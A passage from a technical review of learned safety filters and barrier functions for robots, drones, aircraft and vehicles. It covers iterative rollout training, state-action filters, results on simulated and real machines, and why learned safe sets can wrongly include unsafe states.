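So and colleagues use the same repetition with their policy neural barrier function. They prove that a filter built on the exact rollout value of π keeps the system safe from every state where π would, whatever controller it supervises. They then treat the filtered controller as the next π. They replace the old function in each round, whereas Squires and colleagues keep the maximum. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the score is a sum of rewards, such repetition converges quickly under certain assumptions, but So and colleagues say it is unclear whether this holds when the score is the worst moment of a run. After two repetitions on a smoothly moving cart, the safe set covered almost every state from which failure is avoidable.

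They used at most three repetitions in any experiment and compared the result with five other kinds of filter:

- a network trained to satisfy the barrier condition directly, with a hand-chosen set of states labelled as safe
- a network trained to satisfy the condition only at the edge of its safe set
- a hand-written barrier function that ignores the limits on the machine's actions
- a predictive filter that plans a safe path at each step
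- a barrier function found by algebraic optimisation, for machines whose equations are polynomials

| Simulated machine | What it had to avoid | Controller under test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Leaving the stretch from −1 to 1 | Applies no force | Only the new method was both as safe as possible and no stricter than necessary |
| Segway | Tilting more than 54 degrees or moving more than 2 from the centre | Applies no force | Much larger safe region than the other methods |
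| F-16, 16 state variables | Leaving an allowed range of altitudes | Dives nose-first at the ground | Much larger safe region than the other methods |
| Two quadcopters, 12 state variables | Hitting a moving obstacle or losing contact with each other | Flies in circles and ignores both dangers | About 90% fewer unsafe states than the next best method |

According to the project page, the F-16 also had to avoid extreme angles of attack, where the nose points too far from the direction of flight.

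The quadcopters are the hardest test of repeating the procedure, because their first fallback policy was the unsafe circling controller. The obstacle could move faster than the quadcopters, and their velocity controllers responded slowly, so they had to start evading early while staying within communication range. Many starting states led to failure at first, but after two repetitions almost none did. Some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable under any policy.

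This is good evidence that repetition can turn an unsafe controller into a useful fallback policy. The comparison with other methods is harder to interpret. Predictive filters often rely on a known safe region where their plans can end, but the one tested here had none, and the hand-written function did not account for action limits. Because safe regions are difficult to find in practice, So and colleagues chose these conditions, but a team that had one might see a smaller gap between the methods. For the F-16, the published map of the safe region covers a two-dimensional slice of a 16-dimensional space, so it does not show most combinations of speed, attitude and altitude.

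The team also tested the quadcopter task on hardware, using two custom-built drones and Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, as the moving obstacle. The filter kept the drones away from Spot and within communication range of each other. The team provides photographs and a video but no number of trials or failure rate, so the flights show that the filter can run on real drones but not how often it would fail. They did not verify that any of their trained networks satisfies the barrier condition, and they stress that they cannot claim a safety guarantee without that check.

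## How can a filter judge an action without predicting the next state?

A fitted value ĥ(x) scores only states, so the filter still needs the next state x′ for every candidate action. The simulator may be too slow to compute these states at every control step. The alternative is to learn the effect of actions in advance from the same kind of simulated runs.

### Learning the change in score

Squires and colleagues add a second network, Δĥ(x, u), which predicts how much the score changes if the machine takes action u in state x. The filter admits u if

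Δĥ(x, u) ≥ −λ ĥ(x).

This is the barrier condition with the next score written as the current score plus the change, so x′ no longer appears. For the two aircraft, the filter evaluates Δĥ for each of the nine combinations of turn rates. If there are too many actions to search, the filter can use the fallback policy's action, which always satisfies the exact condition inside the safe set.

The training labels for Δĥ cannot work as the paper prints them. The label for a run is the lowest safety measure from the first step onward, minus the lowest safety measure of the whole run including the start. Removing the start from the list cannot lower the minimum, so the label is never negative. A network trained on such labels would never learn that an action can lower the score. The cart at p = 0.6 with v = −0.8, which scores 0.24 under full braking, shows the problem:

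| First action, then full braking | Next score | True change | Label as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (speed up towards 0) | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0 (coast) | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 1 (brake) | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.5, the score may fall by at most 0.12, so the filter should reject the first action and admit the other two. With the printed labels, it would admit all three. Subtracting h(x), the rollout value of the starting state, fixes this but requires a second run under the fallback policy alone. Squires and colleagues report no error figures for Δĥ and do not say whether they used it in their aircraft simulations.

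### Scoring the action itself

A state-action barrier function replaces both networks with one function Q(x, u) that scores a state and a candidate action together. He, Shi and colleagues introduced the idea in *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) to make filters faster for machines whose equations are known. Their 2025 paper extends it to machines whose equations are unknown.

The definition concerns a function Q and a set S of states, which must meet three conditions:

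1. S is not empty, and no state in S has failed.
2. In every state in S, at least one action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0.
3. From every state in S, any action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to a state that is also in S.

The filter applies whichever action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 is closest to the requested one. If the machine starts in S, the second condition ensures that such an action exists, and the third ensures that the machine is still in S afterwards. The same argument applies at every later step, so the machine stays in S and, by the first condition, never fails. Whether Q is valid depends on the dynamics f, but the filter never has to evaluate f.

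Any ordinary barrier function h yields a state-action barrier function:

Q(x, u) = min{ ρ(x), h(f(x, u)) }.

Its set S is the safe set of h. An action scores zero or more exactly when the machine has not failed now and the next state is in S. He and colleagues also divide the second term by 1 − λ, which changes the size of a score but not its sign, so the same actions pass.

A designer who has h can learn this function from recorded transitions alone, by computing the label min{ρ(x), h(x′)} for each state, action and next state and fitting a network to the labels. If h is a rollout value, the designer doesn't need to fit h first. The designer can start the simulator at x, apply any action u once, and let the fallback policy choose every action after that. The lowest safety measure in this run equals min{ρ(x), h(x′)}. So the procedure of Squires and colleagues needs only one change, a random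 first action, to produce labels for a state-action barrier function.

He et al. left this approach out of their experiment because they thought it unrealistic to have a barrier function for a vehicle but no model of it. Yet they cite methods that learn barrier functions without a model, including the one Zhang, So et al. used for teams of robots.

### Slowing down before the edge

With the rule Q(x, u) ≥ 0, the filter lets the machine run right up to the edge of the safe set, as an ordinary filter does at λ = 1. In the cart's state above, all three actions pass. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, recover the smaller filter rates by comparing each action with the best one available:

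Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − λ) V(x), where V(x) is the highest Q(x, u) over all actions u.

For the cart, V(x) = 0.24. At λ = 0.5 an action must score at least 0.12, so the filter again rejects speeding up and allows coasting.

Oh and colleagues tested the rule in the car-racing simulator Assetto Corsa, treating its physics as a black box. The network's inputs were 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the nearest opponent, plus the steering, throttle and brake commands. The safety measure was the smaller of the distances to the edge of the track and to the opponent. Training took 12.8 million simulator steps and more than three weeks on one graphics card.

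They then divided 83 people into three groups, who drove with this gradual filter, with no filter, or with an abrupt filter that took over completely once V(x) reached zero. Both filters used the same learned scores but chose actions differently. Drivers with the gradual filter were safer and more satisfied than those without a filter. Compared with the abrupt filter, the gradual filter gave drivers more control, comfort and satisfaction and was at least as robust.

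### Learning from the best continuation

The rollout construction judges an action by what one fallback policy can do afterwards. Reinforcement learning can instead aim for the best possible continuation. The exact score Q* then satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the score of one step through the scores of the next:

Q(x, u) = min{ ρ(x), highest Q(x′, u′) over all actions u′ }, where x′ = f(x, u).

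A recorded transition includes the next state x′, so training doesn't need the dynamics model f. The states where at least one action has Q*(x, u) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, because they include every state from which it is possible to avoid failure forever.

The equation has other solutions, such as a very low constant. He and colleagues prove that Q* is the highest of them, and that every solution with at least one score of zero or more is a valid state-action barrier function. Such a solution is valid because, if Q(x, u) ≥ 0, both terms of the minimum must be zero or more, which means that the machine has not failed and that some action in the next state also scores zero or more. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) uses essentially these two properties as sufficient conditions for a valid filter. Solutions lower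 than Q* are therefore safe but stricter than necessary.

He and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards high scores, to steer training towards the highest solution. The theorem covers only exact solutions, so it doesn't rule out the risk that a network that only roughly satisfies the equation will give scores that are too high, and the extra term increases that risk. In their vehicle study, the safe sets learned with the term were generally larger than those learned without it. None of the sets included failed states, but they could still include states from which failure is unavoidable.

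In theory, repeated updates converge to Q* if the scores start at min{ρ(x), ρ(x′)}, which accounts for only one step ahead. Each update accounts for one more step, so the scores can only fall as they approach Q*. This convergence is no longer guaranteed once a network approximates the scores.

### Learning from an expert

He and colleagues offer a second route for designers who have a controller that is safe from some starting states. The designers only need to run this controller, called the expert, and don't have to know its formula or which starting states it is safe from. A run counts as safe if it violates no constraint and reaches a terminal set of states, where the task is finished or the machine can stay safe from then on.

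The method trains two functions, Q for state-action pairs and q for states. It makes q as large as possible on average, subject to three requirements:

- q(x) is at most zero in states from which the expert is not safe.
- The expert's action scores at least β q(x), where β is a fixed number from 0 to just below 1.
- The next state's q is at least as high as the score of the action that led there.

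Suppose the expert is safe in state x and q(x) is zero or more. The second requirement then guarantees that the expert's action passes the filter. The third guarantees that any other action that passes also leads to a state where q is zero or more. He and colleagues prove that an exact solution is a valid state-action barrier function. They can also bound the effect of learning errors for this route, which they cannot do for reinforcement learning.

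### A car among four obstacles

He and colleagues tried both routes on a simulated car that had to reach the centre of a square with four round obstacles. The car's state consists of its two position coordinates, speed and heading. The controller sets acceleration and steering every 0.05 seconds.

The expert route used a controller that combines a pull towards the goal with a push away from obstacles, run from 10,000 random starts for 200 steps each. The reinforcement learning route used a million random state-action pairs. The expert's safe set was smaller because the expert sometimes fails. From one start, its pull and push balance at a point inside an obstacle, and it gets stuck there. The filter learned from the expert scored this start as unsafe and did not prevent the violation. The filter learned through reinforcement learning steered the car around the obstacle to the goal.

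They then compared the reinforcement-learning version with an indirect filter, which used a learned model of the car both to construct an ordinary barrier function and to predict next states. All 141 starting states lay inside both filters' learned safe sets. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation.

| Controller | No filter | Indirect filter | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
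| Pull towards the goal only | 58.2 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Pull and push | 81.6 | 80.9 | 100 |
| Network trained for the task only | 70.9 | 79.4 | 96.5 |
| Network trained with a penalty for violations | 82.3 | 89.4 | 100 |

The state-action filter did better with every controller. It also improved the pull-and-push controller's task performance, cutting the accumulated squared distance from the goal from 373 to 156. With the other three controllers, it improved safety but increased this distance. The filter took 2 to 3 milliseconds to compute an action. A controller that plans 20 steps ahead with the true model was also safe in every run but took 33 milliseconds. With a 25-step plan it took 81 milliseconds, longer than the car's time step.

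He and colleagues suggest that the indirect filter did worse because errors in its model added to errors in its barrier function. They also trained the state-action functions with an extra margin of 0.2 in the safety measure but mention no such margin for the indirect filter, which may be another reason. The task also leaves room for error, because at its top allowed speed of 1 the car can stop within 0.2 seconds and a distance of about 0.1, so the doomed states form only a thin band around each obstacle. Even so, the task-only network violated a constraint from five starts that the filter's own function had scored as safe.

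### Finding the nearest admissible action

A filter that scores state-action pairs with a function Q doesn't need to predict the next state, but it still has to search for the action nearest to the proposed one that scores high enough. If Q is an ordinary neural network, the admissible actions can form a region of any shape.

He et al. (2023) require Q to be a concave quadratic function of the action in each state. The admissible actions then form a convex set, and standard software can quickly find the one nearest to the proposed action. They tested this on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, from 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. The quadratic filter took about 1 millisecond per step, compared with 2 to 3 for a filter with an unrestricted network. When both were trained with a safety margin, the quadratic filter was safe in every run and the unrestricted one in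 92 to 97% of runs. The unrestricted network can represent more functions, but the optimiser sometimes failed to find a good action with it.

An even simpler shape is a flat boundary. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a network that takes a state and outputs a hyperplane separating safe actions from unsafe ones. For the cart, whose action is a single number, the hyperplane would be a limit such as "accelerate by no less than −0.4". The method trains the filter directly, without a dynamics model or a barrier function.

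Such simple shapes exclude some safe actions. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or right but can't drive straight ahead, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges. A flat boundary or the quadratic form can admit only one of them. He and colleagues object to hyperplanes partly for this kind of strictness and partly because the method has no formal safety guarantee.

### When no action passes

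In a doomed state, every action's correct score is negative, so an ordinary filter has no action to choose. For example, the cart is doomed at p = 0.5 with v = −1. If it brakes fully after the current action, speeding up scores −0.26, coasting −0.15 and braking −0.05. All three actions take the cart over the line, but braking overshoots it by the least.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, handle this case and the ordinary one with the same rule. They learn Q from the Bellman equation with a discount, and a second network supplies the best next action for the training target. A third network acts as the filter. It takes the state and the requested action u₀ and outputs a corrected action u in one pass, so no search takes place while the machine is running. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

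‖u − u₀‖² + w max{ 0, δ − Q(x, u) },

where δ is a safety margin and w is a large weight. If the requested action scores at least δ, the sum is zero when the filter leaves it alone. If it scores less, the penalty pushes the filter towards the nearest action that scores δ. If no action reaches δ, the penalty applies everywhere and the filter moves towards the highest score, which means the least predicted harm.

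How close the chosen action's score gets to the highest score depends on w. Let D be the largest distance between any two available actions. The action that minimises the sum has a sum no larger than that of the highest-scoring action, whose squared distance from the request is at most D². Its score is therefore at most D²/w below the highest. If the action is a single number between −1 and 1, D is 2, and a weight of 100 limits the shortfall to 0.04. A trained network only approximates this minimum.

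A fourth network, the task policy, learns with the filter in place and receives only the task reward. It can therefore learn to avoid requests that the filter would change.

The first test used a smoothly moving cart that had to stay between −1 and 1, although its reward was highest at −2 and 2. FAITH always kept the cart safe from starts where failure was avoidable. From the 350 starts where failure was unavoidable, the cart's worst overshoot averaged 0.1499, the same as with the mathematically optimal controller. But when the weight w was cut to a quarter of its usual value, almost no run stayed safe, even from starts where failure was avoidable.

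On a standard benchmark in which a simulated car drives in circles, FAITH was again always safe. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the filter network with a search through 1,025 random actions, safety fell to 97% and each step took 18 times as long. A task policy trained without the filter earned a reward of 9.0 instead of 19.2.

The largest test used the Unitree G1 humanoid, with 29 joints. In simulation, the robot had to keep its whole body out of a zone that represented a person. The main baseline was a filter based on a crude model that treats the robot as a point whose velocity can change instantly. The table shows results over 4,096 runs, with the baseline at its safest setting and at a less strict one.

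| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | After a push: safe runs | After a push: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Crude model, strictest | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| Crude model, less strict | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

In walking, FAITH was as safe as the strictest setting and earned roughly the same reward as the less strict one. After a push, it was less than one percentage point safer than the strictest setting and earned much less reward. The robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. This is the right choice under the definition used here, because a fall does not count as a failure.

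In the pushed runs where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion into the zone averaged 0.153 with FAITH, 0.165 to 0.175 with the crude model and 0.253 with no filter. These figures don't measure how hard the robot would have hit someone. The team also ran the controller on a real G1 with boxes in place of a person, but collected no failure statistics. The team says FAITH has no formal guarantee because of the discount, the finite weight and learning errors.

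### Passing gradients through a black box

Another way to avoid checking actions is to train a policy whose actions already satisfy the barrier condition. This normally requires gradients, which measure how the next score would change if the policy acted slightly differently. But a black-box simulator returns only the next state, not its derivative with respect to the action.

Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, combine the simulator with an approximate model that does have derivatives. They fit this model to simulated data and use it to predict a next state x̂. Then they form

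x̄ = x̂ + (x′ − x̂),

where x′ is the simulator's true next state and the training software treats the bracket as a constant. The value of x̄ is exactly x′, because the two predictions cancel. But when the software computes how x̄ depends on the action, it ignores the bracket and uses the approximate model's derivative.

Suppose a model of the cart underestimates the brakes and predicts a next velocity of v + 0.08u instead of the true v + 0.1u. At v = −0.8 with u = 1, the model predicts −0.72, the simulator returns −0.70, and x̄ contains −0.70. The derivative with respect to u is 0.08 instead of 0.1. Training therefore uses the action's true result and corrects the action in the right direction, but the step is slightly the wrong size.

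Qin and colleagues use this technique to train a barrier function and a policy together. They penalise the barrier function if it gives a starting state a value below zero or a dangerous state a value above zero. They penalise both the barrier function and the policy if a step violates the barrier condition. A further term keeps the policy close to a controller designed only to reach the goal.

They tested SABLAS on a simulated drone among 1,024 other drones in a city and a ship among 32 others in a valley. Training used only motionless traffic, but the tests also included moving traffic. The learned policy eliminated nearly all the time the goal-seeking controller spent in danger, and it almost always reached its goal. Three reinforcement-learning methods with safety constraints tended to improve either safety or success in reaching the goal at the expense of the other. SABLAS also needed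 about a tenth as much data as those methods, with one million samples plus 10,000 to 100,000 for the approximate model, compared with ten million. The policy was less safe when the team trained it on that model's predictions alone, without the simulator's true next states.

SABLAS suits a designer who can replace the controller. Its policy is less useful for supervising a human pilot or someone else's software, because it proposes its own action instead of judging theirs. A filter built on the SABLAS barrier function would again need to predict the next state. The method also relies on differences between successive states, which sensor noise can obscure on a real machine.

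### The price of scoring actions

A state-action function has more inputs than a state function, so it takes more data to cover them. He and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the need for samples increases only "mildly", but in 2025 they wrote of "dramatically more samples". Their pendulum experiment used 40 grid values for each of two state variables and one action variable, which made 64,000 points. A grid over states alone would have had 1,600. Each additional action variable would multiply the total by 40. Random sampling avoids the full grid, but a humanoid with 29 joints still has far more possible actions than any data set can cover.

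The training data also has to include actions that a sensible controller would avoid, since otherwise the network's scores for them are unreliable. In the cart test of FAITH, Zhang and colleagues let the network that seeks the safest action control some of the training runs. When they left these runs out, safety fell from 100% to 84% on average. Collecting the data inevitably involves violating the constraints, according to He and colleagues. These violations are harmless in a simulator but may rule out learning on the real machine.

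A filter that scores the requested action directly avoids the errors of a prediction model. Whether this helps depends on whether an action's effect on the score is easier to learn than its effect on the state. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on simulated robots that see through a camera. One filter scored the requested action directly. The other used a learned model to predict the next state, as a compressed image, and then scored that. Across six image encoders and three tasks, with the encoders unchanged, predicting first led to fewer violations in 10 of the 18 combinations and scoring directly in the other 8.

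Predicting the next state before scoring could greatly reduce or increase violations. In one task, a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. With the DINO encoder, the model predicted images well, and predicting first cut the average number of violations per run from 3.5 with direct scoring to 1.9. With the R3M encoder, the predictions were poor, and predicting first raised violations from 1.9 to 8.1, more than the 5.0 with no filter. Retraining the encoder for safety usually reduced violations further, but the prediction model no longer worked with the changed encoder, so only direct scoring could benefit without training a new model.

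## Why can a learned safe set contain unsafe starting states?

The proof that a filter keeps a machine safe assumes exact rollout values, but in practice the filter uses the fitted value ĥ(x), which can be too low or too high. Squires and colleagues acknowledge that they lose the strict guarantee once they fit a network. Because of fitting errors, the machine may still fail from some states in a learned function's safe set, so *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) calls that set only a candidate.

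An estimate that is too high can make the network score an unsafe state as safe (false-safe), and one that is too low can make it score a safe state as unsafe (false-unsafe). Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, argue that a false-unsafe state only reduces performance, while a safety monitor exists to rule out false-safe states.

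An overestimate puts an unsafe starting state in the learned safe set only if it raises a negative value to zero or more. For example, a state with a true value of −5 stays outside the set if the network outputs −4. Small overestimates are therefore dangerous only near the boundary, where the true value is just below zero.

Failed states are easier to exclude than doomed ones. A designer can build the network so that its output never exceeds the safety measure:

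ĥ(x) = ρ(x) − r(x),

where r is a network that cannot output negative numbers. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, no failed state can then count as safe, however badly r is trained, but a doomed state still can. For the cart at p = 0.5 with v = −1, the safety measure is 0.5 and the correct deduction is 0.55. Any deduction of 0.5 or less puts this doomed start in the learned safe set.

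### The strip below the edge

At v = −1, the cart's rollout value is p − 0.55, so the true edge of the safe set is at p = 0.55. Suppose the network's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

| Position | True value | Chance that the network scores it as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.50 | −0.05 | 31% |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 16% |
| 0.35 | −0.20 | 2% |

Adding up these chances over all positions below the edge gives the expected width of the falsely admitted strip. With d as the distance below the edge,

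∫ P(error ≥ d) dd, from d = 0 upwards, = 0.1/√(2π) ≈ 0.04.

Above the edge, the network wrongly rejects safe positions over a strip of the same expected width. The errors average out to zero, but they don't offset each other in practice, because rejecting safe positions causes needless braking while accepting unsafe ones lets the cart cross the line.

If a tester drew starting positions at random between 0 and 4, about 1% of them would fall in a strip 0.04 wide. However, a filter with a rate of 1 lets the controller move the system up to the edge of the learned safe set, so if the controller pushes towards the line, the system spends much of its time near the strip.

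Having more actions to choose from increases the danger, because an error on any one of them can make the starting state look safe. Suppose that all nine combinations of turn rates for two aircraft lead to doomed states, and that each state's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the scoring error. Each combination then has a 16% chance of scoring zero or more. If the nine errors were independent, at least one combination would pass in 79% of such cases.

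### Labels that are already too high

Even a perfect fit reproduces any errors in the training labels. If the simulator ends each run after five steps, a cart that starts at v = −1 has travelled only 0.40 by then, but it needs 0.55 to stop. The labels therefore place the edge of the safe set at p = 0.40, which creates a false-safe strip 0.15 wide, almost four times as wide as the strip from fitting errors. More runs of the same length would not make the strip narrower.

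In their humanoid experiments, Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot still safe at the end of a run would remain safe. They concede that this may not hold in practice, which would bias the labels.

The simulator also has to check the safety measure often enough. Two aircraft heading straight at each other, each flying at 15 metres per second, get 30 metres closer every second. If the simulator records their distance only every two seconds, it may record 30 metres before they meet and 30 metres after they pass through each other. Both distances exceed the minimum of 25 metres, so a head-on collision gets a label of 5. This would happen for one in six head-on starting distances.

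Skipping checks can only raise the recorded minimum, but simulating the motion with a longer time step can cause errors in either direction. For the cart, the longer step overestimates the stopping distance as 0.55 instead of 0.5, so the error is on the safe side.

Some methods need the designer to mark a set of states as safe before training. If this set is too large, no valid barrier function is consistent with it, as So and colleagues explain. The network then violates the barrier condition and learns a safe set larger than the true one.

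Randomness causes a different problem. If two runs from the same start can end differently, a network trained with squared error learns the average of their labels. Suppose the cart starts at p = 0.6 with v = −1, and its brakes work at half strength in one run out of 20. With good brakes it stops at 0.05. With weak brakes it travels 1.05 and stops at −0.45. The average label is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × (−0.45) = 0.025,

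so even a perfectly trained network scores the start as safe, although one run in 20 fails. Recording the worst of several runs from each start helps, but 20 runs would still miss the weak brakes 36% of the time.

In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) criticise safety scores designed for deterministic systems because they ignore randomness and don't correspond to the probability of staying safe. They add that, over an infinite future, this probability is usually zero from every state unless some policy can rule out failure. It is more useful to ask how fast the probability falls as the time horizon grows.

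In a toy example, a system on a grid moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6, and otherwise moves to another neighbouring square or stays where it is. After a while, the chance that the system is still safe falls by the same factor at each step, and the starting square affects only how high that chance is.

Other methods that rely on averages can also miss rare disasters. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to reinforcement learning that only caps the expected cost of violations, because it can still permit rare catastrophic failures. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to the worst outcomes during training. Its simulated mobile robot had fewer collisions than robots trained on averages alone.

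### Obstacles that are harmless one at a time

A filter can also produce false-safe states by taking the lowest of several scores, even if each score is exactly right for its own obstacle. For example, a car driving into a dead end may be able to avoid the left wall by steering right and the right wall by steering left. The score for each wall is positive, so the lowest is too, but no single action avoids both walls.

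Taking the lowest value of several barrier functions can produce a safe set that contains unsafe starting states, because each obstacle may require a different action. Taking the highest value doesn't have this flaw, because the filter can follow the fallback policy of whichever function has that value.

Jang and Xiao tested this on a Dubins car, a simple simulated vehicle with a limited turning rate. Even when the scores for individual obstacles were exact, using the lowest one misclassified states in every arrangement with several obstacles, and the car collided in 1.3% of the runs in dead ends.

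### Where examples are rare

A fitted value can be wrong even near the training data, because the network has to generalise between examples. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) attributes the errors of learned filters to states both inside and outside the training distribution. According to Jang and Xiao, false-safe errors concentrate in situations with few training examples, such as crowded obstacles and long horizons.

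Jang and Xiao trained six earlier methods, each of which has to handle many obstacle arrangements without retraining, and compared the results with an accurate grid calculation. In every scene of nine kinds of arrangement, three of the methods produced false-safe states, which are unsafe states scored as safe. The same three recognised at least 98% of the truly safe states in each kind, so a method can recognise nearly all the safe states and still accept unsafe ones. Jang and Xiao then started the car in states that each network had scored as safe and let it follow that network's own safety policy. In the worst kind of arrangement, the three methods had collision rates of 1.1%, 2.7% and 14.6%. Jang and Xiao's own method, which they train to err towards underestimating safety, had no collisions and no false-safe states in these nine kinds, and failed only in more crowded scenes.

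The data can also lack the actions that a filter has to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot arm handling a bag. If a safety policy collects the training data, it may never grasp the bag. The network then learns how to stay far from failure but gets almost no examples of dragging the bag along the table, which is the kind of action a task controller will command.

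Tan and colleagues found that unskilled behaviour can be better training data than skilled behaviour. They trained safety scores for three simulated walking robots on existing recordings, then tested how well the scores filtered random actions. On two of the robots, scores trained on recordings of random actions worked best, ahead of those trained on recordings from experts or mixtures of skill levels.

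### Targets that contain earlier errors

Recursive targets contain the network's own estimates. Chen and colleagues point out that these are usually inaccurate early in training, which biases the targets.

If the target uses the best next action, the errors also tend to push it upward. Suppose three actions are equally good and the network's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the three scores is then too high by 0.085 on average, because the action with the highest score tends to have a positive error. Enwerem and colleagues describe this overestimation as a general weakness of such methods that leads to poor policies in highly random environments.

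Jang and Xiao prove a related result for continuous time and known equations of motion. They consider networks that learn the best achievable value by fitting an equation between neighbouring states. A value function can have creases, for instance where steering left and steering right are equally good. Training samples almost never land exactly on a crease, so the equation may hold at practically every sample and still fail on the crease. They show that a function that has the correct values at horizon zero and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below the true value, but may be above it.

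The earlier finding that an exact solution of the recursive equation can only be too low doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the equation holds at every state along a run and that no values are fixed in advance. Jang and Xiao saw the effect in networks they retrained for each scene. After 10 to 48 minutes of training per scene and a correction that removed all detected false-safe states, 0.2 to 0.7% of the runs still collided.

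A long horizon leaves more room for errors to build up. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) derives a bound for machines with known equations. If a network is off by at most ε₁ at the final time and violates the equation by at most ε₂ anywhere, its error with a time τ still to go is at most

ε₁ + ε₂τ.

If both are 0.01, the bound is 0.02 with one second left and 0.11 with ten seconds left. The bound is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel.

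### Small errors over many rounds and steps

To enlarge the safe set, Squires and colleagues use the higher of the old network's output and the new run's result as the training label. They don't estimate how much this inflates the scores, but a simple model gives a rough estimate for states where the new round brings no real improvement and the correct value stays the same. If the old network's errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the new run is exact, the label keeps every positive error and replaces every negative one with zero. On average, the label is then too high by s/√(2π), or about 0.4s.

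Now suppose the next network learns this average excess and adds a fresh error with the same standard deviation. If a network is too high by m standard deviations on average, the next label is too high by

m Φ(m) + φ(m)

standard deviations, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the label, in standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.01 |

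For the cart at v = −1, a network trained on the fifth round's labels would have a false-safe strip about 0.11 wide instead of 0.04. The strip's growth depends on new errors, since a network that exactly reproduced its earlier output would stay at 0.4.

In the aircraft simulations, runs started from states that the network scored as safe. Over the five rounds, 0.0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5% of these runs ended in a collision, compared with about 9% without a filter. The collision rate didn't rise steadily, and Squires and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to noise in the fit.

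Errors can also add up during one run. As a second illustration, with an invented error rate, suppose that at every step the filter has a 0.1% chance of passing a fatal action, one that takes the machine from a safe state to a doomed one. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one fatal action in 500 steps would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Real errors are correlated, because the trained network is a fixed function and successive states lie close together. If the network scores one state too high, it probably scores the next one too high as well. If the errors came in stretches of 50 steps but still made up 0.1% of all steps, only about 1% of runs would contain an error. Because the network is fixed, the errors also stay at the same states. A machine that repeats a route through one of these states will meet the error every time, and a controller that keeps proposing actions that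 the filter has to override may eventually reach one.

### How much error is tolerable?

In 2023, Tan and colleagues worked out an error tolerance for another kind of safety score, which counts safe steps instead of recording the worst moment. The machine earns a reward of 1 for each step that does not end in failure. A failure earns 0 and ends the run. Each later reward counts less by a factor γ. With the best possible actions, the value V*(x) is

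- 1/(1 − γ) for a state from which the machine can stay safe forever
- at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) for a doomed state that must fail within k steps.

If every doomed state fails within H steps, a gap of at least γᴴ/(1 − γ) separates the two groups. Subtracting a threshold R that lies inside the gap turns V* into a barrier function. A learned value can serve as well, provided that it is off by less than half the gap at every state:

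largest error < γᴴ / (2(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.99, a safe state has a value of 100. With H = 10, doomed states score at most 9.6 and the tolerance is 45, which is why Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive. (Their worked example gives a different formula and a tolerance of 47, which would leave no room for a threshold.) But with H = 500, a doomed state can score 99.3, and the tolerance shrinks to 0.33. Moving γ closer to 1 would widen the gap between safe and doomed values again, but slow learning.

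The theorem limits the largest error over all states, but training only reduces the average error over the states in the data. Tan and colleagues show what can go wrong on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The cart fails if it moves more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. Tan and colleagues chose γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 50. With these settings, a doomed state would count as safe, even if its value were exact, if the controller could delay failure for about 70 steps.

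The paper introduced two measures of a learned barrier function. Validity is the share of sampled states where the function meets both requirements of a barrier function. Coverage is the share of sampled states where the function's value is zero or more. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Network | Return (maximum 500) | Error in the recursive equation | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
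| Plain | 493 | 2.43 | 0.476 | 0.767 |
| Output limited to the possible range | 500 | 2.09 | 0.752 | 0.477 |
| Plain, with extra training on failed states | 465 | 0.96 | 0.603 | 0.595 |

The plain network balanced the pole almost perfectly, although it met the barrier requirements at fewer than half of the sampled states. A controller can choose the higher-scoring action as long as the scores are in the right order, but a filter works correctly only if each score is on the correct side of the threshold. A good controller also keeps the pole nearly upright, so its return provides no information about states near failure. The error in the recursive equation is not a reliable guide to validity either, because the network with the smallest error was not the most valid.

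With both improvements, the network reached a validity of nearly 1. But when Tan and colleagues used the best network to filter random actions, some runs still became unsafe. They point out that validity is only statistical evidence, since they estimate it from samples.

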